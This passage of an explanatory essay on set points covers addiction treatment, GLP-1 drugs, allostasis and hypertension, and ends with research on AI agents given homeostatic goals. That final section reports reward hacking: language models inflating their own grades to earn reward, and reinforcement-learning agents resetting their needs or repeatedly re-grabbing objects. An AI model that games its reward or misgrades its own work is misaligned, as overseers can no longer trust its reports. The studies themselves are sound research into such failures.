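Other experiments support the broader idea. In 2008 Marcello Solinas and colleagues gave mice cocaine and then moved some of them to large cages with toys and running wheels. After a month, a priming dose of cocaine no longer revived these animals' preference for the place where they had received the drug. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave rats with a deficit, which would explain such findings, but so would less stress or having more to do. Rat Park changed company, space and activity at once, so even a perfect replication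 could not show which of them mattered.

### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

The Vietnam War provided a rough human counterpart to these experiments. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap, pure and easy to find. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed about 900 US soldiers who had returned in September 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had been addicted there. Of that fifth, only about 5 per cent became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12 per cent within three years, although many more used heroin again.

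These figures are evidence against the idea that heroin addiction always leaves a need that drives people back to the drug, but they don't show what protected the soldiers. At home heroin cost more, was less pure and was harder to get. The soldiers had also left the danger and boredom of the war, along with the places and people they associated with the drug, and had gone back to families and jobs. Most had smoked heroin rather than injected it. A recovering set point, the loss of drug cues and a higher price could each explain the low rate of relapse.

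The army had also given them a strong reason to stop. From mid-1971, soldiers had to pass a urine test before they could fly home, and those who failed had to stay for detoxification. Many regular users managed to stop in time.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

Clinics use the same principle in contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for drug-free urine samples. In a scheme that Stephen Higgins and colleagues developed for cocaine users, the first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each consecutive one was worth $1.25 more than the last. Every third clean sample in a row earned a $10 bonus, and a positive sample reset the voucher to $2.50. A patient who gave 36 clean samples over twelve weeks earned $997.50.

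The scheme worked well in a randomised trial of 40 patients, which Higgins and colleagues published in 1994. All the patients received the same counselling. Of those who also got vouchers, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks for patients with vouchers and 6.0 weeks for those without.

Researchers changed only the reward in this trial, so it supports a causal conclusion that the Vietnam figures can't. Many people with an addiction can turn down a drug for a modest reward, provided it comes soon and reliably. That is hard to explain if drug-taking is a habit that persists regardless of its consequences. But it is consistent with either a raised need or a strong desire, because a large enough competing reward can outweigh both. The vouchers also don't seem to remove whatever causes the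 addiction. In 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials and found that, typically about six months after the payments ended, the odds of abstinence were only 22 per cent higher than after other treatments.

### Can an appetite drug reduce drinking?

The GLP-1 drugs that doctors prescribe for obesity also seem to reduce drinking. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports on a US survey that included 368 people who had taken one of these drugs. Nearly half of those who drank when they started said they had cut back within three months. But the survey is weak evidence of an effect compared with a randomised trial, because people who are trying to lose weight often drink less anyway.

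| Trial | People | Length | Effect on drinking | Effect on other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide injections | 127 | 26 weeks | No overall difference in heavy drinking days | None on smoking |
| Semaglutide injections, low dose | 48 | 9 weeks | Fewer drinks per drinking day, but as many drinking days | Fewer cigarettes (13 smokers) |
| Semaglutide injections, full dose | 108 | 26 weeks | Fewer heavy drinking days | None on smoking (31 smokers) |
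| Semaglutide tablets | 50 | 8 weeks | Fewer heavy drinking days | Fewer days of cannabis use (11 users) |

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the full-dose trial, which found the largest effect. All the patients had obesity, wanted treatment for their drinking and were offered cognitive behavioural therapy. Over 26 weeks, heavy drinking days fell from about 17 a month to about 5 with semaglutide and about 9 with a placebo. NIH's announcement, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), gives the reduction with semaglutide as 41.1 per cent, but that figure is in percentage points. The number of heavy drinking days fell by about 72 per cent from its starting level.

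A blood marker of alcohol use makes the result more convincing. Patients on the placebo said they had cut their drinking by almost half, but their average marker level did not change, so they probably overstated their progress. In the semaglutide group, the marker itself fell by nearly half. However, 57 per cent of the semaglutide group had nausea, compared with 7 per cent of the placebo group, so many patients could have guessed which treatment they were getting. The trial also did not check whether patients went back to drinking after the injections stopped, the way people regain weight after stopping these drugs.

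### Do eating and drinking share a control?

Alcohol contains about 7 kcal per gram, and the patients in the semaglutide group had been getting roughly 500 kcal a day from it. Semaglutide might therefore have reduced their drinking only by reducing their appetite for energy. Klausen and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not measure how much the patients ate. Patients who lost more weight on semaglutide also cut their heavy drinking more, but this doesn't show which change caused the other.

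In the tablet trial, according to the medical news service epocrates, people drank less without losing weight, so weight loss probably didn't cause the drop in drinking. *GLP-1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that exenatide weakened the response of the brain's reward regions to alcohol cues, which suggests that the drug affects wanting.

Some results look more like an effect on fullness. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) found that people on a low dose drank as often as before but had less each time. They also drank less when the researchers served them their favourite drink in a laboratory, although only 25 people provided data for that comparison. A signal that normally ends a meal might also end a drinking session. But the low dose also reduced craving from week to week, which an effect on fullness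 alone would not explain.

Nicotine, cannabis and opioids contain no calories, so they offer a cleaner test of whether GLP-1 drugs reduce more than the appetite for calories. The results for smoking conflict, and the cannabis result comes from 11 people. For opioids, Science News' *Taking a weight-loss drug reduced a craving for opioids* reports a promising early trial of liraglutide, but the trial included only 20 in-patients and lasted three weeks, according to Freethink's *Weight-loss drug reduces cravings for opioids in small study*. *Efficacy of the GLP-1 receptor agonist semaglutide* describes a larger trial in outpatients who still use opioids while taking medication for their addiction.

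Even if a GLP-1 drug clearly reduced use of all these substances, that would not show what they share, because it could work by lowering a common set point, weakening the pull of cues or reducing the pleasure of each dose. The tablet trial's researchers caution that semaglutide may not help people who drink for relief rather than reward, according to Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026). If a lowered baseline drives relief drinking and semaglutide acts mainly on reward, it should help relief drinkers less. A trial could test this, and help narrow down the mechanism, by grouping patients according to their reasons for drinking before assigning them to treatment.

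## Is allostatic overload a failure of set points or the price of moving them?

About 95 per cent of people with high blood pressure have no identifiable local cause, such as a narrowed kidney artery or a hormone-secreting tumour, according to Lee (2019) in *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*. Their condition, called essential hypertension, can last for decades. The reflex that steadies blood pressure still works in these people, but around a higher level. Something may have displaced the set point, or the body may have raised the pressure to meet a demand that never ends, damaging the arteries as a result. The theory of allostasis began as an argument for the second explanation.

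### Strokes in Cleveland

In the mid-1960s the neuroscientist Peter Sterling, who was also a social activist, knocked on doors in poor Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland, Ohio. Many of the people who answered had a sagging face or walked with a crutch after a stroke, a sight that was rare where he lived. Sterling tells the story in his chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004), edited by Jay Schulkin. The biologist Joseph Eyer had collected evidence that strokes, heart disease and hypertension are more common where migration, unemployment, segregation or divorce disrupt people's lives. Microscope studies had found nerve fibres on all blood vessels and on most hormone-secreting cells, so the brain could signal both directly.

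Sterling and Eyer (1988) named the resulting theory allostasis. The brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts many variables together to supply it, overriding the local loops that would resist the change. Sterling's main argument for this arrangement is that it is efficient. At full effort the muscles use about 22 litres of blood a minute, 18 times as much as at rest. If every organ kept its own reserve for such demand, the body would need a bigger heart, bigger lungs and more food. Instead, the brain cuts the flow to the kidneys and gut to a quarter or a fifth and diverts the difference to the muscles. Separate loops that each defended one organ's supply could not prioritise one organ over another in this way.

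Sterling relies on a 24-hour blood pressure record from one healthy adult, published in 1969. The man's pressure stayed around 110/70 for two hours, then fell to 80/50 when he dozed off in a lecture. It rose to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin and to 170/90 during sex, and fell as low as 55/30 while he slept. It was far below its most common level for about as long as it was above it. Sterling concludes that the body was not defending 110/70, which was only the most frequent demand.

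The blood pressure record rules out a fixed target but not a moving one, because a room's temperature would swing in a similar way if someone kept turning the thermostat up and down. To find out whether the body defends its current level, researchers have to raise or lower the pressure and see whether the body resists the change.

### How the pressure reflex comes to defend a higher level

The reflex depends on baroreceptors, nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the carotid arteries in the neck. Higher blood pressure stretches the walls and makes the endings fire faster. The brainstem then weakens the nerve signals that tighten blood vessels and speed up the heart, and the pressure falls. When pressure drops, as when someone stands up, the reflex works in the other direction.

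Blood pressure can rise during exercise or stress because signals from higher brain centres and from the working muscles reset this reflex, which would otherwise counteract the rise. *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors* concludes that the reflex keeps regulating pressure, but around a level that suits what the animal is doing. The new setting can briefly outlast its cause. In one experiment described in *Emotional Stress and Cardiovascular Complications in Animal Models*, blood pressure was back to normal 30 minutes after a session of restraint, but the reflex took 60 minutes.

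A sustained rise in pressure also resets the reflex, sometimes within 20 minutes. *Linear and nonlinear identification of the carotid sinus baroreflex* gives two kinds of explanation. Connective tissue attached to the nerve endings may slowly stretch, which would reduce the strain on the endings at a given pressure and so produce a false reading. The reflex can also be reset in the brain, which is closer to moving the set point. This must be what happens when raising the pressure in one carotid artery resets the response to the other, because the pressure at the other artery's sensors hasn't changed. Researchers have struggled to tell a false reading from a moved set point with body fat, but for this reflex they can record from the sensory nerve, and both seem to occur.

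Once the reflex that controls blood pressure has reset to a higher level, it works against treatment that lowers the pressure. For example, a reflex that centres on an average pressure of 95 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) might re-centre on 120 after months of high pressure. If a drug then brought the pressure down to 105, the old reflex would have lowered it further, but the reset reflex would speed up the heart and tighten the vessels because the pressure is now 15 below its set point. *Silent Effects of High Salt* describes such a change in people who eat too much salt for years, and adds that the kidneys' control of salt and water also shifts to the higher pressure.

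### What raises the pressure in the first place?

A reflex can defend a new level of blood pressure without having created it. In 1973 Allen Cowley and colleagues cut the baroreceptor nerves of dogs and found that the animals' blood pressure swung widely but its long-term average changed little. They concluded that the reflex smooths out variations but does not set the chronic level. Cowley's colleague Arthur Guyton argued that the kidneys set it. They excrete more salt and water as pressure rises, and the loss of fluid lowers the pressure until excretion matches intake. The pressure at which the two match is a settling point. On Guyton's account, hypertension can last only if something changes how much the kidneys excrete at a given pressure.

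Later experiments pointed to a larger role for the reflex. *Neurocardiology* describes how Terry Thrasher left dogs with the nerve from only one carotid sensor intact, then restricted the blood flow to that sensor, which lowered the pressure there but not in the rest of the body. The dogs' blood pressure rose by 22 mmHg and stayed up. A working loop had turned a false reading into a real deviation. The lasting rise also suggests that the sensor did not fully reset, or the pressure would have come back down.

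The experiments with cut nerves are harder to interpret than they first seemed, since the brain may reorganise after losing a major input. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* likewise argues that even if blood pressure doesn't stay raised after such surgery, this doesn't prove that the reflex has no long-term role. A simulation in *A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* led to the same conclusion about resetting, although its builders had to fit 23 of its 46 parameters to data.

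Sterling (2012), in a later paper also titled *Allostasis*, attributes high blood pressure to the brain. When the brain keeps expecting a need for high pressure, it makes the kidneys retain salt and water, tightens the blood vessels and increases the appetite for salt, all at once. *Hypertension*, a 2016 review, discusses a different possibility, that the brain raises the pressure to protect its own blood supply. In a strain of rats that develops hypertension, the arteries to the brainstem are narrow before the pressure rises. If people resemble these rats, high blood pressure successfully corrects a different variable, the brain's blood supply.

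### From adjustment to wear

High blood pressure wears down the arteries, whatever its cause. The neuroscientist Bruce McEwen and the psychologist Eliot Stellar named such wear allostatic load in 1993. It can build up when stress comes too often, when the body fails to get used to a repeated stress, or when a response doesn't switch off. Many people whose blood pressure stays up for hours after a stressful arithmetic test, for example, have a parent with hypertension. Load can also build up when one system responds too weakly and another overreacts. Too little of the stress hormone cortisol, for instance, leaves inflammation unchecked.

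This changed the meaning of "allostasis". Ramsay and Woods point out that Sterling and Eyer had described a way of regulating the body as efficiently as possible, whereas many later writers use the word for regulation that strains the body or is diseased. Koob and Le Moal's hedonic allostasis follows the later usage.

In 2003 McEwen and the biologist John Wingfield distinguished two types of overload. Type 1 is an energy shortage. A small bird might need 60 kilojoules a day to stay alive and another 20 to find and digest its food. If a storm raises the energy needed for foraging by 30 kilojoules and the bird can find only 90 kilojoules of food, it is 20 short. Stress hormones rise, and the bird abandons its nest, takes shelter and lives on its reserves. These changes reduce its needs until it has energy to spare and can return to normal life.

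Type 2 occurs when food is plentiful but social conflict or another lasting stress keeps the same hormones high. Type 1 ends in a correction if the bird survives, but type 2 does not trigger an escape, and McEwen and Wingfield thought that only learning or a change in social conditions could end it. The two types also differ physiologically, since the active thyroid hormone, which speeds up energy use, tends to fall in type 1 and rise in type 2. Type 2, in which nothing in the body ends the response, resembles human hypertension.

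### Glands that grow under stress

Stress hormones are a well-described case of an adjustment that outlasts its cause. CRF from the hypothalamus makes the pituitary release ACTH, which makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, and cortisol suppresses both earlier steps. The body clears half of the CRF in its blood in about 4 minutes, half of the ACTH in about 20 and half of the cortisol in about 80. Judging by these rates alone, the system should return to normal within hours after a long stress ends.

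In patients it takes weeks or months. Doctors can test the chain by injecting CRF and measuring the response. Three weeks after giving birth, women have normal cortisol but an unusually weak ACTH response, which recovers by twelve weeks. People recovering from anorexia or heavy drinking go through a similar stage. This is odd because ACTH is the main signal for cortisol, so a weak ACTH response should come with low cortisol.

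Karin, Raz and colleagues (2020), in *A new model for the HPA axis explains dysregulation of stress hormones*, explain it by letting the glands change size. CRF makes the pituitary's ACTH-secreting cells multiply, and ACTH does the same for the adrenal cells that secrete cortisol. If C is the mass of the pituitary cells and A that of the adrenal cells, then

dC/dt = C × (k₁ × CRF − w₁)

dA/dt = A × (k₂ × ACTH − w₂)

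where the k's are growth rates and the w's are the rates at which cells disappear. Half of the pituitary cells disappear in about a week and half of the adrenal cells in about two.

The pituitary mass stops changing only when CRF equals w₁/k₁, and the adrenal mass only when ACTH equals w₂/k₂. Neither level depends on the amount of stress. If stress quadruples and stays there, all three hormones rise at first, and the glands start to grow. The larger adrenals make more cortisol from the same ACTH, and over some weeks the extra cortisol pushes CRF and ACTH back to their old levels. Cortisol stays high because only high cortisol can hold CRF down while stress pushes it up. If the feedback through one of cortisol's receptors is weak, cortisol and adrenal mass both end up at about four times normal.

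When the stress ends, the enlarged adrenals keep making too much cortisol. The excess pushes CRF below the level that maintains the pituitary cells, so they shrink below their normal mass. At some point the two abnormalities cancel out. Adrenals at one and a half times their normal size, receiving two-thirds of the normal ACTH, produce the normal amount of cortisol.

| Stage | Adrenal mass | Pituitary cell mass | Cortisol | ACTH response to the test |
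|---|---|---|---|---|
| First days of stress | Normal | Normal | High | Strong |
| After months of stress | Large | Slightly large | High | Weak |
| Soon after stress ends | Large, shrinking | Shrinking | High, falling | Weak |
| Some weeks later | Slightly large | Small | Normal | Weak |
| Months later | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

Cell turnover limits how quickly an enlarged adrenal gland can shrink. A gland at four times its normal size would need two cell half-lives to return to normal even if it made no new cells. That is 24 days with the 12-day half-life that Karin and colleagues assumed.

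Karin and colleagues built the model to explain this pattern, so its match with patients is not an independent test, and the patient groups were small, with 5 to 20 people each. But in the model's equations, cortisol returns to normal before ACTH whatever the growth rates. They also tried other slow processes, including a gradual loss of sensitivity to cortisol, and none produced normal cortisol with a weak ACTH response. Scans show that the adrenals enlarge in major depression and return to their original size after recovery.

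In the model, one long stress might also make the next one worse, because chronic stress can weaken the cortisol feedback that limits how much the adrenals grow. The pituitary releases beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, along with ACTH. If both stay low for weeks after someone stops drinking, this could contribute to the low mood of withdrawal, though Karin and colleagues assumed that the two rise and fall together and did not measure it.

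In this model, stress changes the capacity of the effectors, the glands themselves, but doesn't move any set point. The levels of CRF and ACTH that keep the glands stable are the same before, during and after the stress, and cortisol follows demand averaged over weeks. The trouble afterwards results from an adjustment that worked, and in this case it is temporary.

### Scoring the wear

To find out whether such costs add up to illness, researchers needed to measure them in large numbers of people. In 1997 Teresa Seeman and colleagues devised a score for 1,189 Americans in their seventies. It used ten markers:

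- upper and lower blood pressure
- waist-to-hip ratio
- two measures of cholesterol
- a measure of long-term blood sugar
- cortisol, adrenaline, noradrenaline and another adrenal hormone, DHEA-S

People got one point for each marker that put them in the riskiest quarter of the group. Higher scores predicted death over the next seven years, and the full score predicted it better than the metabolic markers or the stress hormones alone.

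The link has held up, although it is modest. In 2022 Haley Parker and colleagues combined 17 studies and found that people with a high load were 22 per cent more likely to die during follow-up than those with a low load, and 31 per cent more likely to die of cardiovascular disease. If 10 in 100 people with a low load died over some period, about 12 in 100 with a high load would. *Allostasis and allostatic load* reports that scores also rise steadily from the richest people to the poorest, as Sterling and Eyer's theory would predict.

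But the studies don't all measure the same thing. A 2017 review of 21 papers that drew on a single US health survey found 26 markers in 18 combinations. Many scores also set the cut-off for each marker at the riskiest quarter of the sample, so the same person can have a high load in a healthy group and a low one in a sick group. In 2023 Cathal McCrory and colleagues looked for a common standard in data from 67,126 people in 13 cohorts. They proposed five markers: a protein that indicates inflammation, resting heart rate, HDL cholesterol, waist-to-height ratio and long-term blood sugar.

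None of the five is a stress hormone. They are sensible measures of health, but smoking, diet, lack of exercise or inherited risk can worsen each of them without any history of prolonged adjustment. Doctors already knew that people with high blood sugar and large waists die sooner. The mortality studies therefore show that the scores detect poor health across several systems, but they are weak evidence that stress or the strain of regulation caused it.

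### Did physiology need a new word?

Several physiologists doubt that allostasis is distinct from homeostasis. The prefix that Cannon chose, "homeo-", means similar rather than the same. The physiologist Harold Hammel published a model of body temperature with an adjustable set point in 1963, 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's chapter, and others had also described "predictive homeostasis" before then. Among the objections that Ramsay and Woods collect, R. H. S. Carpenter wrote that allostasis is a vague cluster of ideas that always belonged to homeostasis, and Michel Cabanac wrote that it blurs the understanding of regulation. Trevor Day asked why the burden of regulation could not be called homeostatic load.

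These critics are right about moving targets, but Sterling's reply is mostly an objection to a different idea, that the body is trying to keep anything constant. He thinks the body's goal is to survive and reproduce, and that a steady level is only sometimes a means to that. He adds that doctors would focus on the kidney or artery under one theory, and on whatever the brain is preparing for under the other.

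Ramsay and Woods treat chronic hypertension, like body temperature, as a balance between separate loops. To decide whether it counts as allostasis, they would check whether some effectors are working against each other, as in the overheated armadillo. This is more useful than checking whether the level has changed, because it could identify waste that treatment might remove. Karin's model partly supports them, because its glands adapt to weeks of stress through local growth, without a forecast from the brain, although the brain still supplies the stress signal.

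The idea of load adds more, but it lacks a unit. McEwen and Wingfield used energy, which works for the bird in the storm but not so well for type 2 overload, where there is enough energy by definition. Some researchers now propose measuring the extra energy that cells use under chronic stress, on the theory that it is diverted from growth and repair. This might eventually give both types a common scale.

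### Reserves and damage

A single total also doesn't distinguish an animal that is responding hard from one that has little capacity left. Michael Romero and colleagues tried to separate the two in *The reactive scope model* (2009), which divides the level of a mediator, such as a stress hormone or blood pressure, into four ranges. The lowest is too low to sustain life. The second covers predictable daily and seasonal needs, the third is a reserve for emergencies, and in the highest the mediator itself does harm.

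Wear lowers the upper limit of the emergency range. An animal whose hormone level normally varies between 10 and 20 units might at first be able to raise it safely to 60, so a response of 50 does no harm. After several hard years the limit may have fallen to 45, and the same response of 50 is now overload, even though the animal's set point hasn't changed. Romero and colleagues use such differences in range to explain why early experience, previous stress and social rank affect how well animals cope.

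They presented the model as an extension of allostasis, and it deals with the problem of energy by giving each mediator its own scale. But the ceiling is hard to measure. If researchers can locate it only by waiting for damage, they can use the model to explain the damage afterwards but not to predict it.

### A sound regulator in a harmful environment?

Sterling's strongest claim is that nothing is broken in essential hypertension. He argues that the regulator prepares for the demands it has learned to expect, and he faults the society that keeps making them. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, extends this argument to obesity, diabetes and addiction, which he blames on abundance in a species that evolved to match scarce resources to its needs.

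Some evidence about blood pressure fits. Lee notes that pressure is higher at work than at home or during sleep, whether or not people have hypertension, and that some people's pressure is high only in a clinic. From the 1960s, Mario Timio and colleagues followed 144 Italian nuns in a secluded order and 138 other women from the same region. Over the next decades the nuns' blood pressure barely rose, while the other women's climbed with age, although the two groups excreted similar amounts of salt. The women were not randomly assigned to the convent, and the groups also differed in childbearing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stress, but it does show that blood pressure doesn't inevitably rise steadily with age.

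Sterling also argued in his 2004 chapter that drugs don't work very well when they target mechanisms that aren't broken. He cited a diabetic child who had needed emergency hospital treatment 23 times in two years. A drug that blocks adrenaline's effects failed, but the crises stopped after therapists taught the parents to settle their conflicts without involving the child. One case can't establish a general rule, and the rule is wrong for hypertension. In the SPRINT trial, published in 2015, doctors treated 9,361 people, aiming to bring their systolic blood pressure below either 140 or 120 mmHg. The lower target reduced major cardiovascular events by 25 per cent and deaths by 27 per cent, regardless of what the patients' brains were anticipating. Patients given the lower target needed an average of 2.8 drugs instead of 1.8, as one would expect if the body was resisting the change.

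Overload is a failure of regulation if the harmful level persists after the demand ends, and otherwise it is the price of moving the set point. Blood pressure that is high only in a clinic comes down when the patient goes home, and enlarged adrenals shrink within months. The regulator can still reverse these changes. But thickened arteries and a reflex reset to a higher pressure can keep blood pressure up after the original reason has gone. The body is then defending a harmful level that no longer serves any purpose, which is a failure even if every earlier step was a sensible response.

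## What has happened when artificial agents were given set-point goals?

Engineers have built machines with set points for centuries, but only a few experiments have tested whether set-point goals prevent failures in learning agents. In the most thorough one, agents kept their internal needs very close to target but almost never finished the task those needs were supposed to help them complete. In another, language models mostly kept a single variable near its target, but with two, they sometimes pushed one of them thousands of units too high.

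### The case for goals with an upper limit

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise return, the total reward they collect over an episode. If the reward is the number of paperclips made, more paperclips are always better, and a powerful enough agent would have a reason to turn everything within reach into paperclips. AI researchers use this imaginary "paperclip maximiser" as a standard example of a goal with no stopping point.

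The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that animals avoid this problem because for them both too much and too little count as failure. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta stress that excess harms the very goal the agent was pursuing, not just its other goals. For example, drinking ten litres of water in an hour does not leave a person well hydrated.

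In the simplest design, the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared distance of each variable from its target. If one of two variables is 10 units off and the other is on target, the penalty is 100. If both are 5 units off, the penalty is 50, so the agent gains more by correcting whichever variable is further from its target. A maximiser that adds up its goals has no such preference, because 10 and 0 add up to the same total as 5 and 5. Pihlakas expects an agent with several set points to switch between them as needed and to rest once it has met them all.

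A target doesn't remove every reason for extreme measures. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can never be sure of the count, so it can always gain something by counting again or guarding the bin, but the gain is limited. If there is a 1 per cent chance that ten paperclips are missing, the expected squared-error penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1, and guarding can reduce it by at most 1. Whether the agent guards the bin depends on how much effort that takes.

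### Why the reward has a cap

When reward is the reduction of drive, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the limit is exact. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)] = D(0) − D(T)

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Drive can't be negative, so the return can't exceed D(0), the drive at the start.

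Discounting doesn't raise the limit. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the general formula:

return = D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + … + γ^(T−2) × D(T−1)] − γ^(T−1) × D(T)

Every term after D(0) reduces the return or leaves it unchanged. This equation covers any path, including one on which the agent tampers with its own needs, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's covered paths that end at the set point.

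Suppose an agent has three needs, each at 0.5 with a set point of zero. Drive is the sum of their squares, 0.75. If the agent can press a button that resets all three needs, the first press earns a reward of 0.75, the amount by which drive falls. When the needs have risen again to 0.1 each, drive is 0.03 and the agent has lost 0.03 in reward. A second press only earns that back, so pressing the button a thousand times earns no more in total than pressing it once.

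Rewards without this structure have no such limit. In one of Metoyer's comparisons, agents earned a fixed bonus every time they picked up an object. All 20 learned to drop objects and pick them up again, about 297 times an episode, for a return of 77.

Language models that grade their own work are another example. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade the answer from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, so a model could earn more by always giving itself a 1 than by grading imperfect answers honestly. On a summarising task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward.

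Some of the grade inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On the same task, models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect their reward, compared with 0.92 when it did. Mistral also kept doing the work while inflating its grades, and still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

In Africa and Ting's set-up, the reward gives the agent an incentive to cheat. The cap on homeostatic reward removes most of that incentive, because an agent that has met its needs can gain almost nothing by meeting them again. Metoyer tested whether the cap is enough to keep an agent on task.

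### Agents that could reset their needs

The agents lived in small simulated grids and could see only the squares near them. In the first task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, it had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Finishing earned a reward of up to 1, which shrank the longer the agent took.

Each agent also had three needs, which rose a little at every step. Seeing a new view slightly reduced the need to explore, picking up the key met the need to grasp, and opening the door met the need to open. The agent earned reward for reducing these needs, which guided it towards the goal. Some agents could also take an action that set all three needs to zero. This is tampering, because it changes the quantities that determine the reward without any exploring, grasping or opening.

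The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Metoyer ran each version 20 times with different random seeds, for two million steps per run. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

In the first task, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In the second, none of 20 succeeded with it and all 20 without it. The table gives the four versions of the first task, which differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO rescaled the learning signals in each batch to a standard size.

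| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Successes with the reset action | Successes without it | Share of steps spent on resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18.9% |

The agents with the reset action picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. Their episodes lasted more than 600 steps on average, although every layout Metoyer checked could be completed in 26 steps or fewer.

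Metoyer's agents regulated their needs very well. Their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start, and they earned 93 to 96 per cent of the most that any agent could earn from its needs. The simulated rats in the 2017 model of cocaine addiction also satisfied their needs. But in Metoyer's agents, the connection between their needs and the task broke down.

### Was the goal or the learner at fault?

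The reward favoured finishing the task over this behaviour. An agent that doesn't finish gets no task reward, and the cap limits its total to 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task and calculated what an agent would earn by following it, with one or two resets along the way. The total was at least 1.46 on every layout, at every growth rate at which agents had the reset action. The agents that failed earned about 0.7.

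The policy that gets the most reward tampers with the agent's needs once or twice and still finishes the task. In a simplified grid, the agent resets its needs at the first step, and again just before the goal if they grow fast. The resets add only 0.012 or 0.048 to its reward.

Metoyer made most of these calculations after the experiments, and they apply to an agent that can see the whole layout, which the trained agents could not. But other agents with the same limited view learned the task when they had no reset action, so the limited view doesn't explain the failure.

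The press rates don't suggest that the agents became fixated on the button. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it, and so reset its needs, on 14.3 per cent of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often than that. In one version, none of them learned the task even though they pressed the button on only 9.6 per cent of steps, hardly more than the 8.1 per cent among agents for which it did nothing. Their choices overall were close to random. Metoyer therefore cautions against saying that PPO "learns to tamper", and says instead that it fails to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

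Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that pressing at random works nearly as well as pressing with skill. At the slow growth rate, a random agent resets its needs about every seven steps, before any has risen much above 0.04, so it gets almost all the reward from its needs without learning. The small, frequent rewards from resetting may then obscure the rare, large reward for reaching the goal.

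The reset action may also have removed the guidance that the needs provided. Opening the door earns 0.25 when the need to open is at 0.5, but less than 0.002 when a recent reset has left that need at 0.04. An agent that keeps resetting its needs is therefore in much the same position as one that has no needs and gets only the task reward. This fits the results without rescaling, where agents with only the task reward never solved the first task either. With rescaling, 11 of 20 agents with only the task reward solved it, compared with 1 of 20 that could reset their needs, so the reset action must also have done harm in some other way.

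Metoyer attributes the failure to the learner rather than the goal. This is right about the best policy, but whoever builds an agent has to choose a goal that the available learner can learn. By that test, a set of needs that the agent could satisfy without giving anything up was worse than no needs.

### A price on pressing

Charging for each reset changed the result abruptly. Metoyer tried this in the first task, with slow-growing needs and rescaling.

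| Cost per reset | Successes | Share of steps spent on resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops tampering once the penalty for a reset exceeds about 0.011, which lies between the second and third rows. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and only 3 of 20 to succeed. Seven of the 20 still pressed at least once an episode, but all of them finished the task, though they learned it more slowly than agents without the action. These agents had faced the penalty from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding one later would help an agent recover after a long time pressing without it.

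### Failures without the reset action

The 9 agents in the first table that failed without the reset action instead kept dropping the key and picking it up again to meet their need to grasp. When the needs grew even faster, at 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this.

The behaviour earned the agents nothing. In a group with even faster growth, the need to grasp stayed low while the other two needs stayed at or near their maximum of 1, and the agents' return from their needs was between −1.54 and −1.27. Because the drive was squared, the agents should have turned to the neglected needs first. That solution was available and would have given a higher return, but PPO did not find it. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned off the rescaling, and in the second task agents tried it early in training but gave it up.

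Before each main round of experiments, Metoyer wrote down predictions, 23 in all, and nine were not supported. Repeated pick-ups did not persist in the second task, and agents learned no faster with needs that refill than with needs that each give a reward only once. In a separate test, agents whose only need was to explore learned less well than agents with an ordinary bonus for novelty. Most of the benefit of the needs therefore came from Metoyer's choice of grasping and opening, which are steps in the solution, and little came from homeostasis.

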